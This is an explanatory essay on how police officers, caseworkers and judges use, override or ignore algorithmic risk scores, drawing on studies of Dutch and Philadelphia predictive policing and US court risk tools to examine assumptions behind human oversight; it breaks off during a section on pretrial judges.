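# How frontline discretion reshapes algorithmic tools, and what it means for human oversight of AI

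## Frontline discretion, decision aids and the two assumptions behind human oversight

Many public agencies give their frontline staff decision aids. This software supplies a score, prediction, match, recommendation or draft about the person or case in front of them, and the staff member makes the decision. Police officers, judges, child welfare workers and benefit caseworkers all use decision aids in some places.

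Child protection screening in one Colorado county is a typical case. When someone calls the hotline to report that a child may be at risk, a supervisor can order an investigation at once if the danger seems immediate. Otherwise, a team of screeners reviews the report the next day, along with a risk score that ranks the case by the predicted chance of a bad outcome. For *Sibyl* (2021), a study of how to make such predictions usable, researchers first watched the team work without the score. Screening a report took five to ten minutes, much of it spent weighing signs of danger against signs of safety, and the team decided after a minute or two of discussion. With the score, the screeners must use those same minutes to also consider a number computed from records they have little time to read, which may conflict with their impression from the caller's account.

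### Lipsky's street-level bureaucrats

Most researchers interpret such scenes with a theory that predates the software. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) used the title term for schools, police and welfare departments, lower courts and other agencies whose workers deal directly with citizens and have wide say over benefits and punishments. These workers are street-level bureaucrats, and their frontline discretion is the room they have to decide an individual case within, around or against the rules.

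Lipsky's argument starts from working conditions. Resources fall short of the task, and demand grows to meet any new supply. The agency's goals are vague or conflicting, nobody can easily measure whether a worker has met them, and most clients have no choice about being there. A legal services lawyer of the period might be responsible for 80 to 100 clients and be actively working on a dozen. Workers cannot give each case the attention they were trained to give, so they take shortcuts by sorting clients into types, rationing their time and settling into routines. Supervisors see little of this and depend on the same workers to get through the caseload. Lipsky concluded that the workers' routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

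More rules do not solve the problem. Welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that staff could follow only the most basic of them. Where a rule did constrain workers, they found ways round it. Two of Lipsky's examples could almost be about algorithms, because the rule stayed in force while staff controlled the information it was applied to. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority tried to integrate its housing projects with a formula that told staff to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Staff who wanted to keep favouring elderly, poor white tenants told them how to qualify as emergencies, interpreted the exceptions generously and mislaid other people's files, while project managers failed to report vacancies. In Veterans Administration hospitals, a rule barred doctors from treating outpatients unless they expected to admit them.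 Many patients on the pre-admission lists were never admitted. When the administration began to permit outpatient care, the list at one hospital fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and Lipsky inferred that doctors had been listing people for admission just so they could treat them.

The theory does not cover every public job. Lipsky acknowledged that a patrol officer on traffic duty has little discretion, and that lawyers with only four or five cases at a time would behave differently from lawyers with eighty. But the settings where agencies have introduced risk scores often fit his description well. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025) notes that pretrial hearings in the United States, at which a judge assesses a newly arrested defendant, last two to five minutes.

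### Where discretion goes when computers arrive

Lipsky thought society was not ready to let machines make decisions about people. Two decades later, Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described Dutch agencies that had largely done so. In the old student grants office, officials judged each applicant individually and could be capricious. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s the computer was proposing the decisions. Officials were still formally responsible for every decision, but in practice they pressed a button to accept it. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms, the computer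 decided, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. By the turn of the century even the clerks were disappearing, because students entered their own data.

Bovens and Zouridis call an office where officials judge each case a street-level bureaucracy. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials work through software that largely determines the decision, and in a system-level bureaucracy, the software handles routine cases without them. Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion survives even there, but moves from frontline officials to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turn a statute into code and must decide how the software will interpret vague terms. The designers of the student grants system had to do this for travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected their interpretation. A designer's misreading can do wider harm than an official's capricious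 decision in a single case, because the software applies it to every student the rule covers.

The two scholars limited their argument to "decision-making factories", agencies that process thousands of cases under laws with an if/then structure, such as a fixed fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit. They left open whether policing, teaching or nursing would change in the same way.

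*Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2020) draws on long fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. Officers and legal professionals resented predictive software. They feared that it would devalue their experience and let managers watch them more closely, and they responded by dragging their feet and obscuring data. The police were under more direct pressure to use the tools, while the court's professionals could ignore them without consequences. Brayne and Christin conclude that prediction moves discretion to less visible, and therefore less accountable, parts of the organisation.

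These claims call for different inquiries. An auditor can examine discretion that has moved to the designers by reading the code and questioning the people who wrote it, but the code will reveal very little about discretion that has moved into the back rooms of a police station. Which claim fits probably depends on how far anyone could write down the decision in the first place. *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (Putri and Syahrina, 2026) reviewed 21 empirical studies and found that officials had lost most discretion in labour market agencies, where decisions were already standardised, and had kept most in policing. This is the pattern one would expect, but the sample included only one policing study and one judicial study.

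### How a score reaches an official

Developers build a risk score from records of past referrals, arrests or claims. For each case, they establish what the agency had on file at the time and what happened afterwards. A statistical model then finds which combinations of recorded facts tended to precede the outcome. For a new case, the model estimates the probability of that outcome, p = P(outcome | recorded facts), and the agency usually converts it into something quicker to read, such as a band from low to high or a number from 1 to 20. Before the agency uses the model, developers can test it on cases that staff have already decided. The Centre for Social Data Analytics reports in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019) that its research team did this with past child welfare referrals.

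*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes a decision aid used at the child welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers have the caller's account and access to hundreds of data elements about the adults and children involved, including criminal history and earlier contact with child welfare services. No one can use all that data systematically for every call, so the tool condenses it into one score for the likelihood of adverse outcomes in the following months. The county intended the score to help when the caller's information was insufficient or inconclusive. Its guidelines also strongly encourage an investigation for the highest scores.

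A risk score reflects only what is in the records. It is also a probability, which makes it hard to define an error. If ten in every hundred families with a given score later come to harm, the score was not wrong about the other ninety. A score is plainly wrong when someone has entered false data or the software has miscalculated. It can also mislead when the official knows something decisive that no database contains.

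Frontline staff can affect the outcome well before and well after the moment of decision. They often supply the data, so they can shape the input. *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021), a study of Danish caseworkers, cites earlier research showing that caseworkers choose what information to record. Staff also interpret the output. One screener may treat a score of 14 as grounds for an investigation, while another may treat it as a reason to reread the file. Staff then make the decision and write the record, which may contain little detail. *Detective Work and Invisible Assessments* (Volckmar-Eeg and Andresen, 2025) followed caseworkers at Nav, Norway's largest welfare institution, as they searched many sources for clues, and found that the reasoning behind the search often went undocumented.

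An agency has a human in the loop when a person must make or approve each decision that the system informs. Putri and Syahrina, using Boos's typology, distinguish this from a human on the loop, where the software's decision takes effect unless somebody intervenes. The distinction matters less if the person in the loop behaves like the Dutch grants officials of the early 1980s.

### The ways officials respond

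Deference means accepting a tool's output without an independent check. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, which *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* defines as overreliance on algorithmic advice even when other sources give warning signals. A screener who agrees with the score after reading and considering the file has not deferred.

Officials show algorithm aversion when they reject or discount an output because a machine produced it. An official who overrides a score for a reason specific to the case is therefore not showing aversion, however often this happens. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising sociological work, links aversion to people's sense that a new technology threatens their agency or power.

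Selective adherence is harder to spot than either. Officials follow the tool when it agrees with what they already believe and discount it otherwise. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) contrasts this possibility with automation bias, noting that people tend to stick with a conclusion they prefer, so a computer's advice may reassure them when it agrees but not change their minds when it doesn't. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* uses the term more narrowly, for officials who adopt advice when it matches a stereotype about a group. A tool can then add to discrimination even if its scores are sound, because officials act only on the scores that fit the stereotype.

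Decoupling means formally complying with a tool while making decisions as before. The official fills in the form, attaches the score to the file and decides as they would have without it. Christin earlier used the word more broadly in *Algorithms in practice* (2017), for the gap between the intended and actual effects of algorithms in newsrooms and criminal justice.

An override is recorded when the agency's system logs a decision that goes against the tool's output. It is unrecorded when someone steers the result by changing the tool's inputs, output or presentation, which leaves no log entry. The Boston clerk who mislaid an application made an unrecorded override of the vacancy formula.

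These responses are hard to tell apart from outside. If an agency's log shows that an official followed the score, the official may have deferred to it, agreed with it after careful thought, accepted it because it suited a prejudice, or adjusted the inputs to get the desired score. Snow interviewed street-level bureaucrats for *From satisficing to artificing* and found that they most often combined the tool with their own judgement. Aversion was the next most common response, and deference was rare. This is some evidence that officials do not simply rubber-stamp scores. But interviews are limited evidence, because someone who defers out of habit may sincerely describe the habit as judgement.

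### The two assumptions

Legislators and agencies that require human oversight of these tools usually rely on two beliefs about the official, often without separating them.

The error-catching assumption is that the human decision-maker will notice and correct the tool's mistakes. Doing so requires more than a willingness to disagree. Suppose a tool gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong. An official who overrides 200 cases at random will correct about 20 of the tool's errors but reverse about 180 of its correct answers, raising the total from 100 errors to about 260. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding helps only when the tool was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. The official therefore needs information that the tool lacks, time to use it, and some sense of when that information matters.

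The use-as-designed assumption is that the human decision-maker keeps to the purpose and limits set for the tool. For example, a score built to help decide which calls to investigate should not be used to argue for removing a child from home. Nesta's *From satisficing to artificing*, an earlier essay with the same title as Snow's study, says that technical failings such as bias and opacity have been debated far more than whether public workers use the tools as designed. *Judging Risk*, a law review article on risk assessment in criminal sentencing, warns that decision-makers may not use the tools this way, and adds that criminal justice lacks the detailed regulations on risk assessment found in other areas of law. Without clear limits, nobody can tell whether an official has kept to them.

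The two assumptions can conflict, because workers who are free to correct a tool's errors can also use that freedom to favour some people over others. One hotline worker might set aside a high score because the criminal record behind it belongs to a man who has left the household. A colleague might set aside an equally high score because the family seems respectable. Both have used the same power, and unless they give reasons, their decisions will look the same on record. Lipsky observed that discretion in general lets workers intervene on behalf of clients and also discriminate among them. The hospital doctors and the Boston housing staff used much the same technique, the doctors to treat people who needed care and the housing staff to keep favoured tenants in the better projects.

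An agency can narrow this freedom by requiring a supervisor's signature for each override or by removing the option to override, but it then loses good corrections along with bad ones. Leaving officials free can instead sacrifice some of the tool's benefits. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a risk instrument whose recommendations judges systematically departed from, which reduced both some of its potential harms and some of its potential benefits.

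The conflict is only partial, because a good design can allow for departures. Allegheny County's does this by offering the score mainly for calls where other information is limited, so a worker who relies on a clear and detailed call instead is using the tool as intended. Problems arise when an official believes the design itself is wrong for the case, or when nobody reviewing the file can tell whether a departure corrected a mistake or did someone a favour.

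### What each kind of evidence can answer

Whether either assumption holds is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on the data researchers use. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to establish that the workers disregarded mid-range scores. A database of final decisions would not have shown what the workers discussed, but transcripts alone cannot show whether a family that the team decided not to investigate later came to harm.

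| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork by an observer | What do officials do with the tool in ordinary work, including off the record? | How common the practice is elsewhere |
| Recordings of meetings | Which scores do officials discuss, and what reasons do they give one another? | Reasons that nobody voices |
| Interviews and surveys | What do officials think of the tool, and how do they say they use it? | Habits they do not notice or would rather not admit |
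| Override counts | How often do officials formally depart from the output? | Unrecorded overrides, and whether the departures were right |
| Case records linked to later outcomes | Did departures correct errors or add them? | What would have happened under the other decision, such as the release of a defendant whom the judge detained |
| Randomised trials | Does giving officials the tool change their decisions or the results? | In agencies, often the reasons for a change; in laboratories, the pressures of the real job |
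| Case reports | By what steps did a particular failure happen? | How often such failures occur |

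## What observers saw police do with crime predictions

Predictive policing uses statistical forecasts to decide where, when or on whom police should concentrate. The programs that field researchers observed in the Netherlands and Philadelphia forecast crime by place. They divide a map into small squares, estimate the chance of a crime in each one during a given block of hours, and mark the squares with the highest risk for patrol. Patrol officers still decide whether to drive there, how long to stay and whom to stop. A supervisor at the station sees very little of this, but a researcher in the back seat or at the next desk can see more. The fieldwork and interviews date from 2015 to 2019, around the time when the technique was, in the words of Police Chief Magazine's *Research in Brief*, "all the rage".

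### The Dutch Crime Anticipation System

The Dutch police introduced the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) in one district in 2013, and more than 90 stations were using it by the end of 2017. Managers hoped it would replace "gut feeling" with decisions based on data. *Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) covers the first 23 months of fieldwork in a large Dutch city, with 410 hours of observation and 18 interviews. *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) extends the account to 31 months.

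A data scientist who had come from marketing built CAS inside the police force, which let the police decide which data went into it. They left out data on individuals to prevent profiling, but the model used area figures such as the number of known suspects living nearby.

CAS divides the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres. To train the model, the data scientists took three years of records for every square and sampled them at two-week intervals, which gave 76 lines of data per square. Each line holds about 50 variables, such as the average house price, the number of one-parent households and the time since the last burglary, and shows whether a particular crime happened there in the following fortnight. A logistic regression then gives each variable x a weight b, choosing the weights that best fit the history:

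P(crime) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The software puts the latest values of the variables into the same formula. It produces a map for each four-hour block of the coming week and colours the squares where the probability passes a threshold, using darker colours for higher probabilities.

### From the map to the briefing slide

The data scientist doubted that patrol officers, whom he called "very eager to act and not very eager to think", would study such maps. The police therefore gave a group of back-office staff the job of putting the output into terms that patrol officers would accept. These staff had previously fetched records for managers and detectives, and their department was known as a place for officers too injured or ill to work on the street. They became "intelligence officers" and had to explain the predictions, for instance by finding out whether poor locks were the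 reason for a forecast of burglaries.

At first, the intelligence officers passed on every prediction. To prepare the weekly overview, they had to choose a time block from a menu 168 times, 42 for each of four types of crime, and type every prediction into a document. Managers found the lists too long and too vague to use. The intelligence officers then tried to work out what lay behind the predictions by asking neighbourhood officers about locks, parking and street lighting, and asking the data scientists which variables had turned a square red. One intelligence officer said that even the top three variables would help, and another described still having to guess.

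Waardenburg attributes this opacity to the volume of data and predictions, which made individual results hard to follow even for the data scientists. That is a little surprising, because the model was a logistic regression, one of the easier kinds to interpret. Anyone with the weights and the values for one square could have listed the variables that contributed most to its score. The predictions were opaque to the intelligence officers at least partly because they had neither. A data scientist explained that the officers did not have to interpret "model parameters or any kind of technical stuff", because they just got the maps.

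Some of the output was plainly wrong. CAS predicted car burglaries in areas closed to cars. Anyone who knows the street can catch that error, but it is harder to notice when a square is merely safer than its colour on the map suggests, because it looks like any other square. The map also regularly covered entire districts in hotspots. Patrols had accidents and emergency calls to deal with and could take on only a few extra places, so the intelligence officers cut the list, which meant deciding which crimes mattered most.

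In November 2017, Waardenburg and colleagues watched an intelligence officer, whom they call Louisa, decide which burglary hotspots to recommend. The system had produced four, two that came up regularly and two that otherwise never appeared. Louisa was unsure and asked her colleague Ben. They picked the new ones, reasoning that patrol officers would get bored with the same places and take an unfamiliar neighbourhood more seriously. There is a case for this, since a forecast prevents nothing if no patrol acts on it, but they did not consider how likely a burglary was in each place.

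A commander told the researchers that officers soon let a general prediction go, but would start searching if they were given a possible suspect. Intelligence officers therefore also looked through other police databases for suspects who might fit the predicted crime, and put them on the single PowerPoint slide that patrol officers saw at the start of a shift. The slide gave the impression that the added information was part of the algorithm's output. The designers had kept individuals out of the model to prevent profiling, but intelligence officers added them afterward, where an audit of the code would not have found them.

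The intelligence officers eventually went beyond selecting and adding. *In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) describes how they went from messengers to interpreters to "curators", who replaced the predictions with their own judgement. One of them said he no longer trusted CAS on nuisance and preferred what the staff themselves could find in the police databases.

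The fieldwork covered one department of about 15 people, and such fieldwork cannot establish what share of the hotspots shown to Dutch patrols came from the software rather than a colleague's hunch. But replacing predictions was probably not limited to that department. Waardenburg also attended regional and national meetings, where intelligence officers from other stations came to insist that it was necessary.

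### How patrol officers received the slide

By the end of the first year of observation, the commander was meeting an intelligence officer before each morning's briefing to hear which crimes, places and times to stress. Intelligence officers also became the main source for the weekly lists of police tasks, which neighbourhood officers had previously written. The neighbourhood officers' choices now looked too idiosyncratic.

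At a briefing in June 2018, a slide paired a CAS prediction of high nuisance with a suspect whom Louisa had found in the databases and added by hand. Several officers who knew of the man objected that he was a much "tougher guy" and that it was ridiculous to keep an eye on him merely for nuisance. The commander overruled them, saying that the information came from the intelligence department, so there would "surely be a reasonable link". The officers accepted this and the briefing ended.

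These officers acted in line with the error-catching assumption. They had information that the slide lacked, noticed the conflict and spoke up. Their objection failed because of where the slide came from, and nobody at the briefing tried to find out whether they were right about the man.

Other officers raised no objection. One had heard how many variables CAS used and concluded that "that machine must really be a monster". Another, Harry, doubted whether anyone could predict a burglar's choices, but called himself "quite a follower" and left such questions to the people who understood them. He also thought neighbourhood officers were subjective and had their own agendas, and preferred to trust the data. But he got the data through Louisa and Ben, who had chosen hotspots for their novelty.

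The officers did defer, but much of what they deferred to was a colleague's work. That colleague had also overridden the software without recording it, before the official who was supposed to exercise judgement had seen anything. Bovens and Zouridis expected discretion to pass from frontline officials to the people who design the software. At this station, much of it passed instead to staff who neither wrote the code nor went on patrol. Pretrial staff have a similar influence before the software runs, when they alter the answers that go into a risk score. In face recognition, an analyst may pick one face from a list of candidates before a detective sees any of them.

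### The Philadelphia experiment

Patrol officers in Philadelphia received their predictions with much less preparation. The city's police department tested HunchLab, a commercial program, in a randomised trial between June 2015 and January 2016. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial's design and results.

HunchLab divides the city into 500-foot squares. A decision tree uses past crime, the time of the week, population figures and the distance to places such as schools and hospitals to predict whether a crime will happen in each square. The program then adds several hundred more trees, each correcting the mistakes of the one before. It converts the result into an expected number of crimes per square and displays the squares with the highest numbers.

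For the trial, HunchLab selected three squares per police district for each eight-hour shift. The researchers sorted 20 districts into groups of four similar ones and randomly assigned one district in each group to each of four conditions. Control districts carried on as usual. In "awareness" districts, officers heard about the squares at roll call and could visit them when they had time. The other ten districts did the same but also dedicated a police car to the squares, marked in five districts and unmarked in five. The first phase covered property crime during the day in summer. The researchers then randomly assigned the districts again for a second phase, which covered violent crime during the evening in winter.

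The researchers accepted two constraints that made the forecasts less accurate. HunchLab had to select three squares in every district, however quiet, and it varied its choices slightly at random because officers in another city had found it boring to keep returning to the same place. Louisa and Ben had also given up some accuracy for variety, for the same reason. In Philadelphia, though, the variation was a software setting that the researchers published, so anyone judging the forecasts can account for it.

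### What officers said in the patrol cars

Eight researchers rode along on just over 100 randomly chosen shifts in the cars dedicated to the squares. In *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer’s craft*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher analysed 101 sets of field notes from these rides, 79 from the property crime phase and 22 from the violent crime phase.

Many of the complaints were about accuracy. Two officers said the program had not moved their square after a homicide about a block outside it, although shootings often lead to retaliation nearby. Another described one square that had dropped off the map within two days, before a homicide took place there, and another that appeared only after a robbery. Officers also resented repetition. One pair said they had patrolled roughly the same squares "three nights in a row" without any violence occurring.

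Some officers thought prediction was impossible, so better accuracy would not have helped. "No computer algorithm can interpret real life," said one. Others wanted to choose the squares themselves, since street officers "know where crime is". Yet officers took little offence at the department's ordinary crime maps, which drew on the same data. Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest this is because officers can interpret a map of past crimes themselves, whereas a predicted square challenges their interpretation.

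The angriest comments were about radio calls. The dedicated cars did not answer calls from outside their squares, and the department had received no extra cars or staff for the trial, so colleagues had to take those calls. Officers could still back up a colleague who asked for help, but many did not understand this at first and feared leaving someone in danger. One observer recorded a "string of curses" after each call that the crew had to ignore. Another officer, who got into a car with ten jobs waiting, made it clear that patrolling the square would not come first.

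Few of the complaints in this last group reflect algorithm aversion. An officer who has to sit in a quiet block while colleagues respond to reports of gunfire would resent the order whether a person or an algorithm had chosen the location. The remark about real life comes much closer to algorithm aversion, because it would apply to any computer forecast.

A minority of officers found the squares useful. One officer with years of experience in her district discovered streets she had never patrolled. Others said repeated visits gave them time to talk to residents and gather information, and a few liked the idea of trying something new.

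Officers in quiet squares also did police work that had little to do with the forecast. One evening in the violent crime phase, they recorded the identity card of a woman begging outside a shop and told her to move along. Later, in a square they considered pointless, they told about half a dozen children playing in the street that it was past curfew. The observer noted that some people could see this as harassment, but that the street was dark and the children might get hit by a car. The trial's instructions didn't forbid any of this. The use-as-designed assumption is hard to apply when the design specifies where officers should go but leaves open most of what they should do there.

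### Were the officers right?

The trial's figures for the control districts help show whether these complaints about the forecasts were fair, because no extra patrols had affected the pattern of crime there. Field notes alone cannot settle the question. Ratcliffe and colleagues counted crimes in the three squares and the squares touching them, since a car could hardly patrol a single city block without driving through its neighbours. For property crime, these areas covered 6.8% of the land in the control districts and contained 13.9% of the crimes committed during the shifts. For violent crime, they covered 5.1% of the land and contained 13.6% of the crimes.

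The forecasts did better than squares chosen blindly, but they missed about 86% of the crimes. On days with at least one property crime, HunchLab's squares achieved on average only 18% to 33% of what the best three squares picked with hindsight would have achieved, depending on the district.

The complaint about three empty nights is weaker. In the trial's control districts, 24 violent crimes occurred in the forecast areas over 460 district shifts, or about one every 19 shifts. At that rate, a crew would see three quiet nights in a row about 85% of the time, so it could hardly tell from them whether the forecast was bad. The near miss is also weaker evidence against the forecast than it sounded in the car, because a homicide a block outside the square would probably have fallen within the wider area that the researchers counted.

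None of this tests the officers' central claim, that they knew better where crime would occur. The trial had no districts in which officers chose three squares of their own each day, which a test of that claim would have required.

### What happened to crime

In districts with a dedicated marked car, the expected number of property crimes in the forecast areas was 31% lower than in control districts. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.208), and the plausible range ran from 73% fewer crimes to 78% more. In the eight hours after the shift, the chance of at least one property crime was about 40% lower, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.072). Roll-call awareness and unmarked cars made no notable difference to property crime. Violent crime was 56% higher in awareness districts and 24% higher in those with marked cars, but Ratcliffe and colleagues warn against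 drawing strong conclusions from either figure because the counts were so small.

Reviewers for CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, rated the programme "Ineffective" in *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*. They also described several of these differences as statistically significant, but the p-values in the trial paper do not support that. The fairest reading is that the marked cars may have helped, but the trial was too small to tell.

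Even if the 31% reduction is real, it would prevent only about one property crime every three or four weeks in each district, because the typical forecast area in a control district had a little under one a week during the shifts. Achieving that would occupy a police car for eight hours every day. The officers who wanted the car back answering radio calls had a reasonable argument, although they made it without these numbers.

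The trial also tested a weaker treatment than intended. In the property phase, at least half of the observed cars were in their patrol areas for only about three and a half hours of the eight-hour shift, and the figure for the violent phase was similar. Arrests, breakdowns and travel took up some of the lost time, and officers may have quietly refused to patrol the areas for some of it. The department's cars had no location tracking, so the evidence for shifts without an observer was weaker. According to CrimeSolutions, it consisted of the officers' own daily logs, cross-checked against records of stops and arrests.

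### Los Angeles and Britain

As in Philadelphia, some officers in Los Angeles believed that their experience beat the forecast. A captain there told the sociologist Sarah Brayne, in an account quoted by Ratcliffe and colleagues, that patrol officers would typically say, "I've been working here 10 years! There's always crime there." The foot-dragging that Brayne and Christin described was different because it came partly from a fear of surveillance by managers. A surprising forecast that proved correct might persuade an officer who thinks forecasts add nothing, but even a very good forecast would give an officer who objects to surveillance no reason to stop resisting.

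For *The 'uberization of policing'*, Sandhu and Fussey (2020) interviewed 40 members of four British police organisations in 2017 and 2019, including frontline officers, analysts, managers and software developers. A chief inspector who was helping to develop a predictive program imagined officers working rather like Uber drivers. A phone would direct them to a hotspot and give them a task, such as a 20-minute foot patrol. He expected resistance, because officers preferred to drive on fast roads towards the city centre and missed hotspots in the side streets. He proposed turning the work into a game, with points for reaching a hotspot and recognition for the highest scores.

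Officers who had used such tools were less impressed. The head of a digital policing unit said that the software predicted retail theft in shopping centres, and added, "Well, no shit!" A detective made a similar point about a tool that picked out people with a recent record of domestic violence. Several interviewees knew that the data were biased. One pointed out that police disproportionately stop and search young black men, so a program trained on those stops would direct officers towards young black men.

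Together, these two criticisms weaken the assumption that officers will catch the software's errors. If the software learns from what officers have recorded, its output will often match what they already believe, including where those beliefs are wrong. An officer who finds a prediction obvious is then in a poor position to catch the mistake. The British interviewees recognised the problem in general terms, and some wanted officers to keep the final decision as a remedy. But that would leave the decision with the same profession whose past decisions had produced the bias.

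The most sceptical said they would ignore the software or switch it off. Others planned to activate it but rarely follow its guidance, a form of decoupling that would defeat the points scheme while appearing to comply. Sandhu and Fussey recorded these intentions in interviews, mostly with participants whom senior officers had helped them find, and an officer who talks of resisting may well follow the phone's guidance on a slow night shift.

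### Why one group accepted the forecasts and the other objected

Officers in Philadelphia saw a map with three squares on it and no reason for any of them, so they could see every odd choice. Dutch officers saw a slide that a colleague had tried to make persuasive by cleaning it up, shortening it and adding suspects. This editing removed much of what might have provoked an objection.

The predictions also took up different amounts of police time. Dutch intelligence officers kept the extra tasks few because they knew how much of a shift went on unexpected calls. The Philadelphia trial took a car and its crew off radio calls for a whole shift.

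Authority also mattered. CAS was national policy, and the commander backed the slide at the June briefing. In Philadelphia, each phase of the experiment lasted three months, and the department had already taken part in several trials, so officers could reasonably expect the squares to go away. Ratcliffe and colleagues describe the department as tolerant of the research but not enthusiastic. Dutch acceptance grew over about two years, and it is unknown whether Philadelphia officers would have become more accepting over a similar period.

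Part of the contrast comes from where the researchers were. The Dutch evidence of acceptance comes from briefings and interviews at the station, so officers who seemed to accept a prediction there may still have patrolled somewhere else. The Philadelphia observers rode in the cars, where they heard crews swear about the squares but also saw them spend hours there. If the research teams had swapped places, the two forces might have looked more alike.

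The observers may also have changed what they saw. Those in Philadelphia belonged to the team running the experiment, which gave officers a reason to exaggerate their complaints and to stay in the squares until the observer left. If officers did stay longer, the observers' records would overstate how much patrolling the squares received on an ordinary day. Waardenburg became part of the intelligence department, where she helped with database searches and showed new staff how to use CAS. She saw more of the work than a visitor would, but she also had a small influence on how the department used the system.

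Officers in both places had no way to add what they knew to the forecast. Philadelphia officers asked the researchers to let street officers help place the squares, but the trial's design didn't allow it. The Dutch data scientists worked in a different building, met the intelligence officers about twice a year and rarely spoke to police managers. When a prediction looked wrong, staff could work around it, complain about it or put something else on the slide, but none of this changed how the model made the next one.

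## What judges say and do with risk scores

Judges can set aside a risk score more easily than patrol officers can leave an assigned square, because American states have generally made the scores advisory. Judges use them at pretrial hearings and at sentencing. At a pretrial hearing, the judge decides whether to keep a newly arrested defendant in jail, release them under conditions such as a cash bond, or release them without conditions. At sentencing, the judge decides the punishment after a conviction. Most of what researchers know about either stage comes from asking judges, since researchers can't observe a judge's reasoning and a hearing may last only a few minutes.

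### A sentencing tool that judges ignored

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to develop a risk assessment tool, and courts began using it in July 2020. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 court officials about it, including 15 judges. Only two of the judges consulted the tool regularly, and neither could recall it affecting a decision. The other judges described it with words such as "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing".

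The tool adds up points for age, gender, the current offence and earlier convictions. A defendant under 21 gets five points for age, for example, and one over 49 gets none. The total runs from 0 to 18, and the software sorts it into low, typical or high risk. The judge sees neither the total nor the category. The sentencing form shows "Additional Information" if the risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is typical. "Additional Information" is a prompt to order a presentence report, a background investigation that might identify someone suited to an alternative to prison. The tool affects a sentence only if the judge orders a report because of the label and then chooses a different sentence because of the report.

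Pruss found organisational reasons why this rarely happened. Judges had settled habits, which varied by county. Some ordered reports for every trial case, some only for serious ones and some almost never, and none wanted to change. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, because in many counties they contained little that a judge could not learn by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for eight more weeks just because "some computer program said so".

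The commission had also weakened the tool in response to opposition. It received more than 100 public testimonies between 2017 and 2019, most of them hostile. *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (Goldrosen and Strange, 2025) describes objections about racial bias, gender discrimination and due process. The commission removed the most controversial features, including the display of the score itself. These changes made the tool less likely to do harm, but also gave judges less reason to look at it.

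Many judges barely knew the tool existed. The pandemic had derailed the commission's information campaign, and all but two judges misunderstood something about the tool. Several asked Pruss to show them where it appeared on the form. One couldn't believe the county was using it and called a supervising judge during the interview.

Little of the judges' behaviour was a reaction to the use of an algorithm, although Pruss calls it algorithm aversion. About half the judges worried that a formula would ignore a defendant's humanity, and one said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot", but these concerns were usually secondary. Of the four judges who were outspoken supporters of risk assessment, only one regularly consulted this tool. One self-described "cheerleader" preferred the more detailed assessment that the county already used.

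The fears that Brayne and Christin described played a larger part in the courtroom that Christin observed, where, according to Esthappan, judges effectively ignored the scores. In *Algorithms in practice*, Christin found that web journalists resisted algorithms in much the same ways as legal professionals, including by gaming and openly criticising them. "Technology changes things, but perhaps not always as much as we think," Christin told Stanford News in *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice*. Judges in Christin's court and in Pennsylvania both left the scores unused, but the remedies would differ. A promise not to monitor judges might help in Christin's court, but it would not help a Pennsylvania judge who could not find the label on the form.

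Pruss tried to recruit 86 judges, and some declined because they knew nothing about the tool, so the 15 who took part were probably better informed than most. Pruss had also supported campaigns against such technology, and two consultants from a group critical of the tool helped prepare the questions. That could have influenced the interviews, but the main finding is supported by the commission's own data, which show that judges did not change how often they ordered reports after the tool was introduced.

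Pennsylvania judges could hardly have caught the tool's errors even if they had paid attention, because the form used the same words for the safest and the riskiest defendants. A judge could not tell whether a score meant high or low risk, let alone whether it was wrong.

### Why a score helps in one case and not the next

Risk scores are more useful to pretrial judges because they have little other information. Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts between July 2022 and July 2023, and spent 50 hours observing hearings in one of the courts. The judges described bureaucratic, legal and political pressures that affected when they relied on a score.

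The bureaucratic pressure was to get through the day's cases. One judge received the reports on each defendant as the case was being called. Another, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, said he normally looked for the reason behind a high score and decided whether he agreed. But he also said scores were most useful when he had just run into court and had no time to read the file, so he relied on them most when he was least able to check them. Judge Williams paid attention only to very high and very low scores, because she learned little from a middling one that she would not have assumed anyway.

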